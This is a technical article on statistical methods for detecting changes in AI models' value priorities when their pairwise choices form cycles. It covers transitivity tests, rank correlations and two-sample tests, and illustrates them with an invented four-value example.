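# Comparing the value orderings of AI models whose pairwise preferences contain cycles

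## Pairwise choices, win rates and cycles

Comparing the value orderings of AI models means finding out whether two models, or two versions of one model, prioritize values such as honesty, care and autonomy differently when those values conflict. Most of these models are large language models, which developers update several times a year, and an update meant to improve coding may also change how the model resolves such conflicts. To detect a change, researchers commonly ask the model to choose between two values or outcomes, repeat this for many pairs, and fit a ranking to the answers. This method comes from psychology and statistics, where Thurstone in 1927 and Bradley and Terry in 1952 showed how to recover a scale from many pairwise judgments.

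The method breaks down when the choices form a cycle. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. It sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. No ordering of the three people reproduces those answers, so there is no earlier ranking of them to use in checking whether a later version's priorities have changed.

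### Forced choice and win rates

Items are the things a model chooses between, and K is the number of items. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), an item is a state of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model sees two items in the prompt, labeled option A and option B, and must reply with one letter. This is a forced choice, so the model may not hedge or call the options equal.

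A model may answer differently when asked again or when the options swap places, so researchers repeat the question and record the win rate, the share of trials in which the model picks item i over item j. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, pool ten trials in each order. Chawla and colleagues present each of the 1,225 pairs among 50 items in four wordings and both orders, and draw several samples under each of the eight conditions. They label the options with random letters so that a preference for a letter is not mistaken for a preference for an item. They discard any answer that matches neither label and enter the rest in a table whose cell (i, j) holds the number of times i won against j. The win rate is this count divided by the number of valid answers for the pair.

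The win rates of i over j and j over i add up to 1. Their difference, the margin, ranges from −1 to 1, so a win rate of 65% gives a margin of 0.30.

A win rate can average over different sources of variation, depending on the study's design. Temperature zero removes most of the chance from a model's output, so repeating an identical question mostly gives the same answer. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) used that setting where the model allowed it and asked each question in 21 wordings, so a 65% win rate there would mean roughly that an option won in 65% of the wordings. Chawla and colleagues sampled at each model's default temperature, so their win rates reflect both chance and wording. Either choice is defensible, but win rates from the two designs are not directly comparable.

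### What a fair comparison of two versions needs

A difference between two tables of win rates is evidence about the models only if the two runs were otherwise alike, starting with the same items in the same wording. The study by Mitic and colleagues tests each pair of values in a concrete scenario. In a low-stakes scenario for helpfulness against autonomy, a user who has had a bad day and has little in savings asks for a resignation letter, effective immediately. The model either goes through the user's finances first or simply writes the letter. Across six model families, the share of choices favouring autonomy fell between the oldest and newest versions by an average of 22 percentage points in low-stakes scenarios and about one point in high-stakes ones. A different mix of scenarios in the second run would therefore have changed the measured shift in autonomy, even with the same models.

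Both presentation orders must appear equally often, because models tend to favor options in a particular position. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, the agent chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. This position bias varies between models. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that the small Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B had a milder bias towards it. If an update changes a model's position bias and the researcher has shown only one order, the result will look like a change in values.

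Balancing the orders can hide a model's bias toward one answer letter. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, describe a dilemma on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 trials in each order. Its balanced win rate is exactly 50%, the same figure that an indifferent model would produce. They recommend reporting, next to the win rates, the share of questions on which the majority letter stays the same when the options swap. For Opus 4.8 this share was 61% of 18 dilemmas through Anthropic's subscription client and 22% with extended reasoning switched on.

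Those two figures suggest that the way the model is accessed also has to stay fixed. Won and colleagues tested the same Opus model through the subscription client and the API. Win rates differed by 31 points on average, and the preferred option changed in four of the 18 dilemmas. The model also refused to choose in 74 of 720 trials through the API, but never through the client. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning had a comparable effect on consistency. They wrote seven graded versions of an outcome and checked whether the win rate against a fixed rival ever fell as the outcome improved. GPT-5.4 Nano passed this test in 25.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.2% with it. If a baseline were measured without reasoning and an update with it, the model would therefore appear to have become more coherent.

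A model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same interface name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Chawla and colleagues used only downloadable models partly for this reason.

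Comparing every pair is safest, but it takes many comparisons when there are many items, so several studies ask about only some pairs. Mazeika and colleagues let an algorithm pick the pairs likely to be most informative. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) uses 1,717 comparisons for 229 acts, about 15 per act, although those acts form 26,106 pairs. Asking about only some pairs makes sense if each item has a single score to estimate. It is of little use for finding cycles, because a cycle of three items can be detected only when all three of its pairs have been compared. When the choice of pairs depends on earlier answers, two versions of a model would also face different questions.

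Finally, each pair needs the same number of samples in both versions. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points with 100 choices and 10 points with 25, so the thinly sampled pairs will show the largest apparent changes from chance alone. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes its dilemmas from Reddit, so the number of choices behind each win rate depends on how often two values clash in people's posts. Discarding answers can also make the samples unequal. Mitic and colleagues put 420 questions to every model but count an answer only if it stays the same when the options are swapped. In the two low-stakes autonomy scenarios, that left 42 usable answers for the newest GPT model and 27 for the oldest DeepSeek model. Their design is otherwise close to what a comparison of versions needs, with five values, all ten pairs, both orders, and successive releases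 from six families.

### An invented example

The figures below are invented. A baseline version of a model and three updated versions choose between pairs of values drawn from honesty, care, autonomy and fairness. Each version makes 100 choices for each of the six pairs, 50 in each order, under conditions that meet all the requirements above.

| Win rate (%) | Baseline | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
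|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over care | 65 | 85 | 60 | 45 |
| Care over autonomy | 65 | 85 | 60 | 45 |
| Honesty over autonomy | 65 | 45 | 55 | 25 |
| Honesty over fairness | 80 | 80 | 65 | 20 |
| Care over fairness | 70 | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| Autonomy over fairness | 60 | 60 | 55 | 40 |

The simplest summary of a column is its majority relation, which records the item in each pair that wins more than half the time. It ignores the size of the win, so 51% and 99% count the same. If no pair is at exactly 50%, mathematicians call the majority relation a tournament, because it resembles the results of a competition in which everyone has played everyone else once.

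In the baseline, honesty beats the other three values, care beats autonomy and fairness, and autonomy beats fairness, so the ranking is honesty, care, autonomy, fairness. Update 2 has weaker preferences on every pair but the same winners, so it has the same ranking. In update 3, the winner of every pair is reversed from the baseline, so the ranking is fairness, autonomy, care, honesty.

Update 1 has no ranking because its majority preferences form a loop. Honesty beats care (85), care beats autonomy (85), and autonomy beats honesty (55, since the table gives honesty 45 against autonomy). Such a loop is called a cycle, and a cycle of three items is a circular triad. Fairness is not part of the cycle because it loses to the other three. Cycles can be longer when there are more items, but any tournament with a cycle also contains a triad, so searching for triads is enough to detect them. Suppose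 A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a triad. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

Cycles can easily arise by chance. Four items form six pairs, so there are 64 possible tournaments (ways to choose a winner from every pair), and only 24 of them are rankings. A model that chose each winner at random, with equal probability, would produce a cycle in 40 cases out of 64. This is one reason to interpret the published rates of cycles in real models carefully.

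### Grades of transitivity

A ranking exists when preferences are transitive, and transitivity of win rates can be defined more or less strictly. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Without ties, a table satisfies it exactly when its majority relation has no cycle. The baseline, update 2 and update 3 satisfy it. Update 1 does not, because honesty beats care and care beats autonomy, but honesty beats autonomy only 45 times in 100.

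Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition. In the same case, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two win rates. The preference for A over C should be at least as lopsided as either of the others because the step from A to C covers both the step from A to B and the step from B to C. The baseline just meets this condition, with win rates of 65 for honesty over care, care over autonomy and honesty over autonomy. Update 2 fails it, with 60 for honesty over care and 60 for care over autonomy, but only 55 for honesty over autonomy. Since 55 is still a majority, there is no cycle and the ranking is intact.

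A moderate condition lies between the weak and strong ones. It requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of the other two win rates. Update 2 fails this condition too, because the smaller rate is also 60. Every table that meets the strong condition meets the moderate one, and every table that meets the moderate one meets the weak one (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020, *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*).

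Chawla and colleagues point out that the strong condition holds in every model that gives each item one score, adds independent noise of the same kind to each, and lets the higher total win. So if update 2's true win rates are the ones in the table, its values can be put in order, but no set of scores in such a model would produce those win rates. The shortfall of 55 against 60 could be due to chance, because each figure comes from 100 choices and has a standard error of about 5 points.

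### Scores, and what a rank correlation takes for granted

Papers in this literature often use the Borda score, which is an item's average win rate against all the others. In the baseline, honesty scores (65 + 65 + 80) / 3 = 70, care 56.7, autonomy 43.3 and fairness 30. The "global winning rate" that Chen and colleagues compute for their four values is also a Borda score. It can be calculated from any complete table of win rates, with or without cycles.

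The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a score s and sets the log-odds of a win equal to the difference in scores:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = s_i − s_j,

where p is the probability that i beats j. Take update 1. An 85% win rate for honesty over care corresponds to a gap of 1.73, and care over autonomy gives another 1.73. The gap between honesty and autonomy must then be 3.47, which predicts that honesty wins 97% of the time. The table has 45%. The model cannot produce a cycle under any choice of scores, because the differences around a loop, (s_H − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) + (s_A − s_H), always add up to zero and so cannot all be positive. Actual log-odds need not add up to zero, a fact that makes it possible to separate a transitive from a cyclic part of the preferences.

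The model is stricter than strong stochastic transitivity. In the baseline, it adds two score gaps of 0.62 and predicts a 77.5% win rate for honesty over autonomy, but the actual rate is 65%. So a set of scores fits even the most consistent column of the table only approximately.

Once each version has scores, the natural way to compare versions is to convert the scores to ranks and correlate the ranks. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares the values that models state with the values their choices reveal, converts ratings of 16 values into ranks from 1 to 16 for this purpose. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. It requires a rank for each item, so using it assumes that every version has a ranking.

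Update 1's preferences form a cycle among honesty, care and autonomy, so any ranking of the three must contradict at least one pairwise preference. Ignoring the preference for autonomy over honesty gives the order honesty, care, autonomy, fairness, whose rank correlation with the baseline is 1. Ignoring either of the other two preferences in the cycle puts care or autonomy first and gives a correlation of 0.4. The same 600 choices therefore support "no change" or "a considerable change" depending on which preference is ignored, and the choices don't settle that. Borda scores make the decision automatically. For update 1 they are 70, 56.7, 43.3 and 30, the same as the baseline's, so a rank correlation based on them is 1 even though three of the six win rates have moved by 20 points and honesty has lost its majority over autonomy.

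Update 2 also correlates perfectly with the baseline, though five of its six preferences are within 10 points of an even split and the sixth is within 15. Update 3 has a correlation of −1 with the baseline, and its preferences are as orderly as the baseline's.

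## Checking whether a model's cycles are more than noise

Update 1 has a cycle among honesty, care and autonomy, but with 100 choices per pair, even a model with a settled order of priorities will sometimes appear to have a cycle by chance. If chance explains the cycle, a ranking may exist after all, and an ordinary rank correlation can compare the versions. A researcher should therefore check whether the cycles are more than noise before using methods that don't need a ranking.

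### Counting circular triads

The simplest check is to count the circular triads in the majority relation. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith gave a formula that needs only a_i, the number of items that item i beats. In a triad that is not circular, exactly one item beats the other two. An item that beats a_i others therefore sits at the top of a_i(a_i − 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of items it beats. The circular triads are the ones left over:

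d = K(K − 1)(K − 2)/6 − Σ a_i(a_i − 1)/2,

where the first term is the number of triads among K items.

In update 1, honesty, care and autonomy each beat two values and fairness beats none, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. Four values form four triads, so d = 4 − 3 = 1. In the other three versions, the values have three, two, one and zero wins, so the sum is 3 + 1 = 4 and d = 0. The formula assumes a winner in every pair. If a pair is tied at exactly 50%, the researcher can compute d with each possible winner and report both results.

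Kendall and Babington Smith turned the count into a coefficient of consistence, ζ = 1 − d/d_max, where d_max is the largest number of circular triads possible among K items. It equals (K³ − 4K)/24 for even K and (K³ − K)/24 for odd K. A ranking scores 1, and the most circular tournament possible scores 0. Four items can form at most two circular triads, so update 1 scores 0.5 and the other versions score 1.

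A model that chose at random between the two values in each pair would make a quarter of all triads circular on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes for a triad's three pairs are loops. With four values, that is one circular triad, which is what update 1 has. A model with no circular triads could also be choosing at random, since random choices produce a consistent ranking in 24 of 64 cases. With only four values, the number of circular triads can't show whether a model's choices are random.

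The count becomes useful with more items. Fifty items form 19,600 triads. If a model chose at random, about 4,900 of these would be circular, with a standard deviation of about 61, so a model with only a few hundred circular triads is clearly not choosing at random. Two coefficients are comparable only if they come from the same number of items, because random choices give an average coefficient of 0.5 with four items but only about 0.06 with 50, where d_max is 5,200.

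A model's remaining cycles may still be noise after random choice is ruled out, because a model with a true ranking will also produce circular triads when two items are close. The loop in update 1 depends on autonomy winning 55 of 100 choices against honesty. A model with no preference between the two would give autonomy 55 or more wins in 18% of runs. If the model chose honesty 52% of the time, it would have a true ranking, yet autonomy would still win more often than honesty in 31% of runs. The other two pairs, at 85%, are not in doubt, so the cycle is as uncertain as its closest pair. If honesty kept winning 45% of the time, it would take about 300 choices between the two for the probability of a chance result to fall below the usual 5% threshold.

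That calculation works for a single triad chosen in advance. A researcher who searches thousands of triads will find many cycles in which one pair has a narrow margin, so they need a test that covers the whole table of pairwise preferences at once.

### The strong-transitivity test

Chawla and colleagues built a test of whether a model's cycles are more than noise, adapting a method from Singh and Davidov's *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024). The null hypothesis is that the choices come from one score per item plus independent noise with the same distribution for every item, which guarantees strong stochastic transitivity. A finite sample from such a model will still show some violations, so the test compares the observed violations with what sampling error alone would produce.

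**The deficit.** The researcher first sorts the items by Borda score. For any three items with i above j and j above k, the deficit is the amount by which the win rate p_ik falls short of the larger of p_ij and p_jk, or zero if it does not fall short. The test statistic is the average over all triads:

D = mean of max( max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik, 0 ).

In update 1, the triad of honesty, care and autonomy has a deficit of 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40. The deficit is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15 for care, autonomy and fairness; 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05 for honesty, care and fairness; and zero for the remaining triad. The average over the four triads is D = 0.15. Two of the three violations involve fairness, which is not part of the cycle. Update 2 has one deficit of 0.05, from honesty's 55% against autonomy, so D = 0.0125. The baseline and update 3 have D = 0.

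The next step is to build the null table, which contains the win rates of a hypothetical model that obeys the null hypothesis and resembles the observed model as closely as possible. That model's scores and the shape of its noise are unknown, so Chawla and colleagues assume that the win rate for a pair depends only on the gap between the two Borda scores and never falls as the gap widens. They then use isotonic regression to find the never-falling curve closest to the data, and force the curve through 50% at a gap of zero. Where the observed win rates fall as the gap widens, the method replaces the values involved with their average.

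Update 1's Borda scores are evenly spaced, 13.3 points apart. The three pairs of neighbours in the Borda order have an average win rate of 76.7%, and the two pairs that are two places apart average 57.5%. Since the win rate should not fall as the gap widens, isotonic regression pools these five pairs and assigns each 69%. Honesty over fairness, the pair with the widest gap, keeps its 80%.

The researcher then uses a bootstrap to simulate the experiment from the null table. For each pair, the computer draws as many choices as the real model made, using the null win rate. It calculates D once the simulated table is complete. Chawla and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated tables whose D is at least as large as the observed D.

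Simulated tables have a positive D even though the null table has no violations, because D counts shortfalls and ignores surpluses. With 100 choices per pair, tables simulated from the null table for update 1 have an average D of about 0.02, and 1,000 simulations would be unlikely to produce a value anywhere near the observed 0.15. For update 2 the average is also about 0.02, which is more than the observed 0.0125, so chance can explain update 2's shortfall.

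| | Baseline | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular triads (of a possible 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coefficient of consistence | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean deficit D | 0 | 0.15 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Average D from noise alone (approximate) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |

One weakness of the null table is that it uses Borda gaps in place of the gaps between the underlying scores. Chawla and colleagues justify this with an approximation that works when the scores are close together. They do not report running the test on data simulated from a single ordering with widely spread scores, which would show how often it gives a false alarm. Anyone who applies the test to new items can run that simulation with little compute, since all of the paper's transitivity calculations took about 1.1 hours of processor time.

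**Fixed prompts and orders.** A table can also fail the test because it pools answers to questions that the model treats differently. If a model ranks the items differently under two wordings, the pooled win rates may violate strong transitivity even though each wording gives a clean ranking. Chawla and colleagues used four prompts that differ in phrasing and in whether they give the model a role (a professional comedian, for the jokes). They therefore repeated the whole procedure within each of the eight combinations of prompt and order, with new Borda scores, null table and bootstrap. For each combination, they recorded the excess, which is the observed D minus the average D of the simulated tables.

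Each of the eight tables holds only an eighth of the choices, so noise is larger and a real violation may no longer be statistically significant. When the pooled table fails the test and a smaller one passes, the size of the excess is therefore a better guide than the p-value. If the excess shrinks towards zero once the prompt and order are fixed, pooling probably caused it. If it stays about the same, the prompt wording and option order are unlikely to explain it, but the cause is still unknown.

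### What the test found

Chawla and colleagues applied the test to seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks had no correct answer. In one, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, and in the other, they chose which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The remaining tasks were factual questions about which of two US cities has more inhabitants and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. On the pooled data, the test rejected the null hypothesis in nearly all of the 28 combinations of model and task.

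Noise also failed to explain the cycles within fixed prompts and orders. The excess is positive in all eight tables for each of the 27 combinations in the paper's appendix (Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives is missing). All 216 tests have p-values of 0.05 or less, whereas chance alone would produce about 11 such results. The appendix doesn't fully support the main text's claim that the p-values are below 0.01, but most of them are 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 simulations can give.

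The violations vary greatly in size. OLMo 3 7B has the largest median excess, 0.092 on the runaway-car dilemmas, so the average triad there falls about nine points further short of strong transitivity than noise would explain. GPT-OSS 20B's excess on the same task is 2.6 points. Qwen 3.6 35B's excess on city populations is only 0.02 points but is still statistically significant. With enough choices, the test detects violations too small to matter in practice, so a report should give the excess as well as the p-value. Gemma 4 31B has a smaller excess than the older Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks, which bears on whether intransitivity can signal drift.

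Moral conflict may contribute to the violations, since six of the seven models have their largest excess on the runaway-car dilemmas. But it can't explain all of them, because all seven models also have an excess on city populations, where there is only one correct order. Chawla and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes placed Denver near New York in size and sometimes near the bottom of the list. A model can therefore fail the test because its estimates of particular items vary, so failure on a set of values does not by itself show that the values conflict.

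### The evidence for few cycles

Mazeika and colleagues seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They collected forced choices among 500 outcomes from 18 open-weight and five proprietary models, with 20 choices per pair, ten in each order. They then sampled triads at random and estimated the probability of a cycle. This probability fell steeply as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest. In the first version of the paper, they report a correlation of −0.79 between the base-10 logarithm of this probability and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

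The trend is clear, but the exact percentages are less certain. The published version gives a logarithm of −1.61 for GPT-4o, which is about 2.5% if the base is 10. It gives −0.484, or about 33%, for a simulated model that answers at random, although random choice should make only 25% of triads circular. The measure is therefore probably not a plain count of circular triads. The published version refers to an appendix for the sampling procedure, but that appendix covers the study's limitations.

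By default, Mazeika and colleagues query about 9,000 of the 124,750 pairs that 500 outcomes form, so few triads have all three pairs compared. Choosing pairs at random would fully compare only about one triad in 2,700. Their algorithm instead favours pairs of outcomes with similar estimated utilities, where the choice is closest, so the cycle rate among fully compared triads could differ from the rate among all triads.

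Even if the figure is right, a rate just under 1% does not mean that a ranking exists. Five hundred outcomes form 20.7 million triads, so a 1% rate would mean about 200,000 cycles. A ranking can still summarize such preferences well, and the utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicted the majority winner in 92% of held-out pairs. The 1% comes from a very mixed list of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. GPT-4o chose its preferred option 90% of the time on average, and such lopsided pairs rarely form cycles. The rate could be much higher among four values that the model chooses between almost evenly.

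### Why both findings can hold

Mazeika and colleagues count a triad only if its majority preferences form a loop, which breaks weak stochastic transitivity. The other study's mean deficit also includes triads that have a consistent order but the wrong proportions, like honesty, care and autonomy in update 2.

Singh and Davidov give an example in which strong transitivity fails well before a cycle appears. They start with three ordered items, where the first beats the second by one unit, the second beats the third by one, and the first beats the third by two. They then add a loop in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by one unit. If the loop has less than half the weight of the order, strong transitivity holds. If it has more than twice the weight, the items form a cycle. Between those weights, the order survives but strong transitivity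 fails.

The invented example shows the whole range if we consider only honesty, care and autonomy and measure weights in margins. In the baseline, the loop has exactly half the weight of the order (0.1 against 0.2), so the baseline only just satisfies strong transitivity. In update 2, both weigh 0.1, so the preferences still form an order but strong transitivity fails. In update 1, the loop weighs 0.5 and the order 0.2, so there is a cycle.

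The type of model also matters. Chawla and colleagues tested models with at most 35 billion parameters, while the lowest cycle rates came from the largest models in the other study, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024.

### A utility model that fails the strong test

Chawla and colleagues list the utility model of Mazeika and colleagues among the models that their test rules out. It does not belong there, because its noise is not the same for every item. Following Thurstone, Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of each outcome as a normally distributed quantity with its own mean μ and its own variance σ². The probability that x beats y is

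P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose outcomes A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0. A and B each have a variance of 0.5, while C has a variance of 8.5 because the model's judgment of it is erratic. The standard deviation of the difference in utility is then 1 for A against B and 3 for both comparisons with C. A beats B with probability Φ(1) = 84%, B beats C with probability Φ(1/3) = 63%, and A beats C with probability Φ(2/3) = 75%. Strong transitivity requires A to beat C at least 84% of the time, so A falls nine percentage points short, even though the model has one utility function and a fixed order, A, B, C. Rejecting the test's null hypothesis therefore does not refute the claim that a language model has utilities of this kind.

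Cycles in the true win rates would count against this formula, because under it an outcome wins more than half the time exactly when its mean is higher. So would violations of the moderate condition, which says that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C is at least the smaller of the other two win rates. The formula always satisfies this condition because √(σ_A² + σ_C²) can never exceed the sum of the other two denominators, so the gap in means from A to C, divided by its denominator, is at least the smaller of the same ratios for A to B and B to C.

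A fairer test of the utility model would replace the larger win rate in the deficit with the smaller one and simulate the null tables from a fitted model with unequal variances. Update 1 would still do badly, because honesty beats autonomy 45% of the time and the smaller of the other two win rates is 85%. GPT-OSS 20B's loop among the athlete, the executive and the old woman would also contradict the utility model if it holds up with more choices. Chawla and colleagues attribute the excess in the seven open-weight models to mixtures of several consistent orderings, but we don't know how much of it comes from unequal variances.

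### Small improvements in an outcome

Ajayi and colleagues used graded outcomes, which leave little doubt about the sensible answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote weaker and stronger versions of outcomes from the list of Mazeika and colleagues, forming ladders of seven steps. GPT-5.5 judged whether each ladder's steps were in the right order and changed only the intended property, and 100 of 146 ladders passed. For each model, the researchers compared every step with 30 fixed statements from other ladders' subject areas, which gave 3,000 curves of seven win rates. A curve passed if the win rate never fell from one step to the next.

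Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed, ranging from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5, which had no training as an assistant, to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When the models chose directly between two steps of the same ladder, they preferred the better one in 97.3% of cases on average. The failures appeared when they compared those steps with a statement from outside the ladder.

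A failure of this kind violates strong transitivity. For example, a model might prefer the improved outcome A+ to the original A and choose A over some statement B in 90% of cases, but choose A+ over B in only 85%. Strong transitivity requires at least 90%. A majority cycle would appear only if the model chose A+ over B less than 50% of the time. The pass rate is therefore closer to the deficit test than to a count of cycles, and it can be low even when the cycle rate is under 1%.

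The results weaken the view that preferences become orderly as models grow. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini passed on 54.1% of curves, about twice the rate of the smaller Nano, but the full GPT-5.4 passed on only 41.3%. With reasoning, Mini passed on 74.3% and the full model on 58.6%. The small Llama 3.1 8B passed on 60.0%, about the same as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning raised the pass rate for every size of GPT-5.4 and slightly for Opus 4.6, but lowered it for GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%. Pass rates also varied widely by subject. With reasoning, models passed on 89% of curves about life and species, 43% about religion and 39% about personal freedom.

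The pass rate is a strict measure, because one fewer win in 20 choices than at the previous step, anywhere along the ladder, is enough to fail. If the 20 choices at each step were independent, two adjacent steps with the same true win rate of 50% would show a drop 44% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero and found that most win rates were near 0 or 1, which leaves less room for chance. However, they did not compare the pass rate with what noise alone would produce, which is the comparison the bootstrap makes. The best-fitting never-falling curve explained 93% of the variation on average, so many failures must be small dips in a curve that otherwise rises.

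### When a rank correlation is enough

A researcher should apply these checks to both versions before comparing them. A model's cycles count as more than noise if the table has at least one circular triad, the mean deficit is clearly larger than noise would produce, and the excess remains when the prompt and the presentation order are fixed. If the table has circular triads but its deficit is within the range of the simulated tables, chance can explain them, and collecting more choices on the closest pairs will usually show which option the model prefers.

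When a model's preferences show an excess deficit but no circular triad, the items still have an order, so a rank correlation is legitimate. But a Bradley–Terry fit would misstate how close some pairs are, so differences between the fitted scores of two versions could mislead.

In the example, the baseline and updates 2 and 3 have no circular triads, and their deficits are no larger than noise would produce, so a rank correlation can compare them. Update 1 has a circular triad and a mean deficit about seven times what noise would produce. Its choices contain no prompt variants, so the last check is to repeat the test separately for each presentation order, using the 50 choices per pair in that order. Unless the deficit disappears in these tests, the cycle survives, and the perfect rank correlation between update 1 and the baseline does not justify concluding that nothing changed. If no cycle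 survives in either version being compared, an ordinary rank correlation is enough.

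## Testing whether two versions choose differently

A cycle rules out a rank correlation, but a researcher can still compare two versions one pair at a time. Each version has a win rate for every pair, and these rates don't depend on a ranking. The researcher then needs to test whether the differences, taken together, are larger than two runs of the same model would produce.

### A chi-squared test on the example

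The simplest test takes the difference between the two win rates for each pair, squares it, divides it by the variance that chance alone would give it, and adds up the results:

X² = Σ (p − q)² / ( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n ),

where p and q are the win rates in the old and new versions and n is the number of choices per pair. If the versions behave alike, each pair adds about 1 on average. Six pairs then give a sum of about 6, and chance pushes the sum above 12.6 in only 5% of runs.

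| Contribution to X² against the baseline | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over care | 11.3 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Care over autonomy | 11.3 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Honesty over autonomy | 8.4 | 2.1 | 38.6 |
| Honesty over fairness | 0 | 5.8 | 112.5 |
| Care over fairness | 0 | 2.2 | 38.1 |
| Autonomy over fairness | 0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| Sum (from unrounded figures) | 31.0 | 11.7 | 214.3 |

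Update 1's test statistic is far above the critical value of 12.6, with a p-value of about 0.00003, although its Borda scores are the same as the baseline's. Update 2's statistic is just below the critical value, with a p-value of about 0.07, so 100 choices per pair are too few to detect its difference from the baseline.

With 200 choices per pair and the same win rates, every contribution would double, and update 2's sum would reach 23.4, with a p-value below 0.001. A second run would not reproduce the win rates exactly, however. If the table's win rates for update 2 and the baseline were the true ones, a test with 100 choices per pair would detect the change in about 72% of runs, and one with 200 in about 97%. Those figures are optimistic, because chance contributes about 6 to the observed sum of 11.7. Subtracting that leaves a smaller true change, which a test with 200 choices per pair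 would detect in only about 70% of runs.

A test aimed at one kind of change needs fewer choices to detect it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which adds up the signed changes before squaring them. If the researcher counts wins for the value the baseline ranks higher, every pair in update 2 moves the same way. The statistic is then about 9.0 against a critical value of 3.84, so 100 choices are enough. But in update 1 two pairs rise by 20 points and one falls by 20, so the changes partly cancel and the statistic is only about 1.6. The researcher must also fix the direction for each pair before seeing the data. The unsigned sum is therefore safer for a version that may contain cycles.

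### The test of Rastogi and colleagues

The chi-squared test relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when there are few choices or when win rates are near 0 or 1. If both versions always pick the same item, the formula divides zero by zero. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points. Rastogi and colleagues designed a test that works with as few as two choices per pair and makes no assumption about the tables, so they may contain any number of cycles.

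Let P and Q be the tables of true win rates for the old and new versions. The null hypothesis is P = Q. The alternative is that the tables differ by at least some amount ε, measured as the root-mean-square difference over all K² cells:

(1/K) √( Σ (p_ij − q_ij)² ) ≥ ε.

Squaring the observed difference in win rates would overstate the true difference, because noise makes the square positive even when nothing has changed. The test therefore uses an estimate without this bias. Suppose item i wins X of n_P choices against j in the old version and Y of n_Q choices in the new one. The statistic is

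T = Σ [ n_P n_Q / (n_P + n_Q) ] × [ X(X − 1) / (n_P(n_P − 1)) + Y(Y − 1) / (n_Q(n_Q − 1)) − 2XY / (n_P n_Q) ],

summed over the pairs. The first fraction in the second bracket is the probability that two choices drawn at random from the old version's answers are both wins for i, which estimates p². The second fraction estimates q² and the third 2pq, so the bracket estimates (p − q)². If the tables are the same, T is zero on average.

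Estimating p² takes two choices, so the statistic leaves out any pair with fewer than two in either version. No other statistic can avoid this requirement. Suppose the old version picks either item with equal probability on every pair, while the new one has a firm preference on every pair, in an arbitrary direction. With one choice per pair, both versions produce a random-looking list of winners, as two indifferent models would. A second choice per pair reveals the difference because the new version repeats its answers. Rastogi and colleagues prove that with at most one choice per pair, any test's probabilities of a false alarm and a missed change add up to at least one half in the worst case.

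The simplest rule is to reject the null hypothesis when T reaches 11K. If the tables are the same, the variance of T is at most 24K², so Chebyshev's inequality limits the false-alarm rate to 24/(24 + 121), or about 17%. This limit holds for any tables, but the rule is far too cautious when there are few items. With four values, the threshold is 44. Update 1 has a T of 4.8, and even update 3, which reverses every preference, reaches only 38.7.

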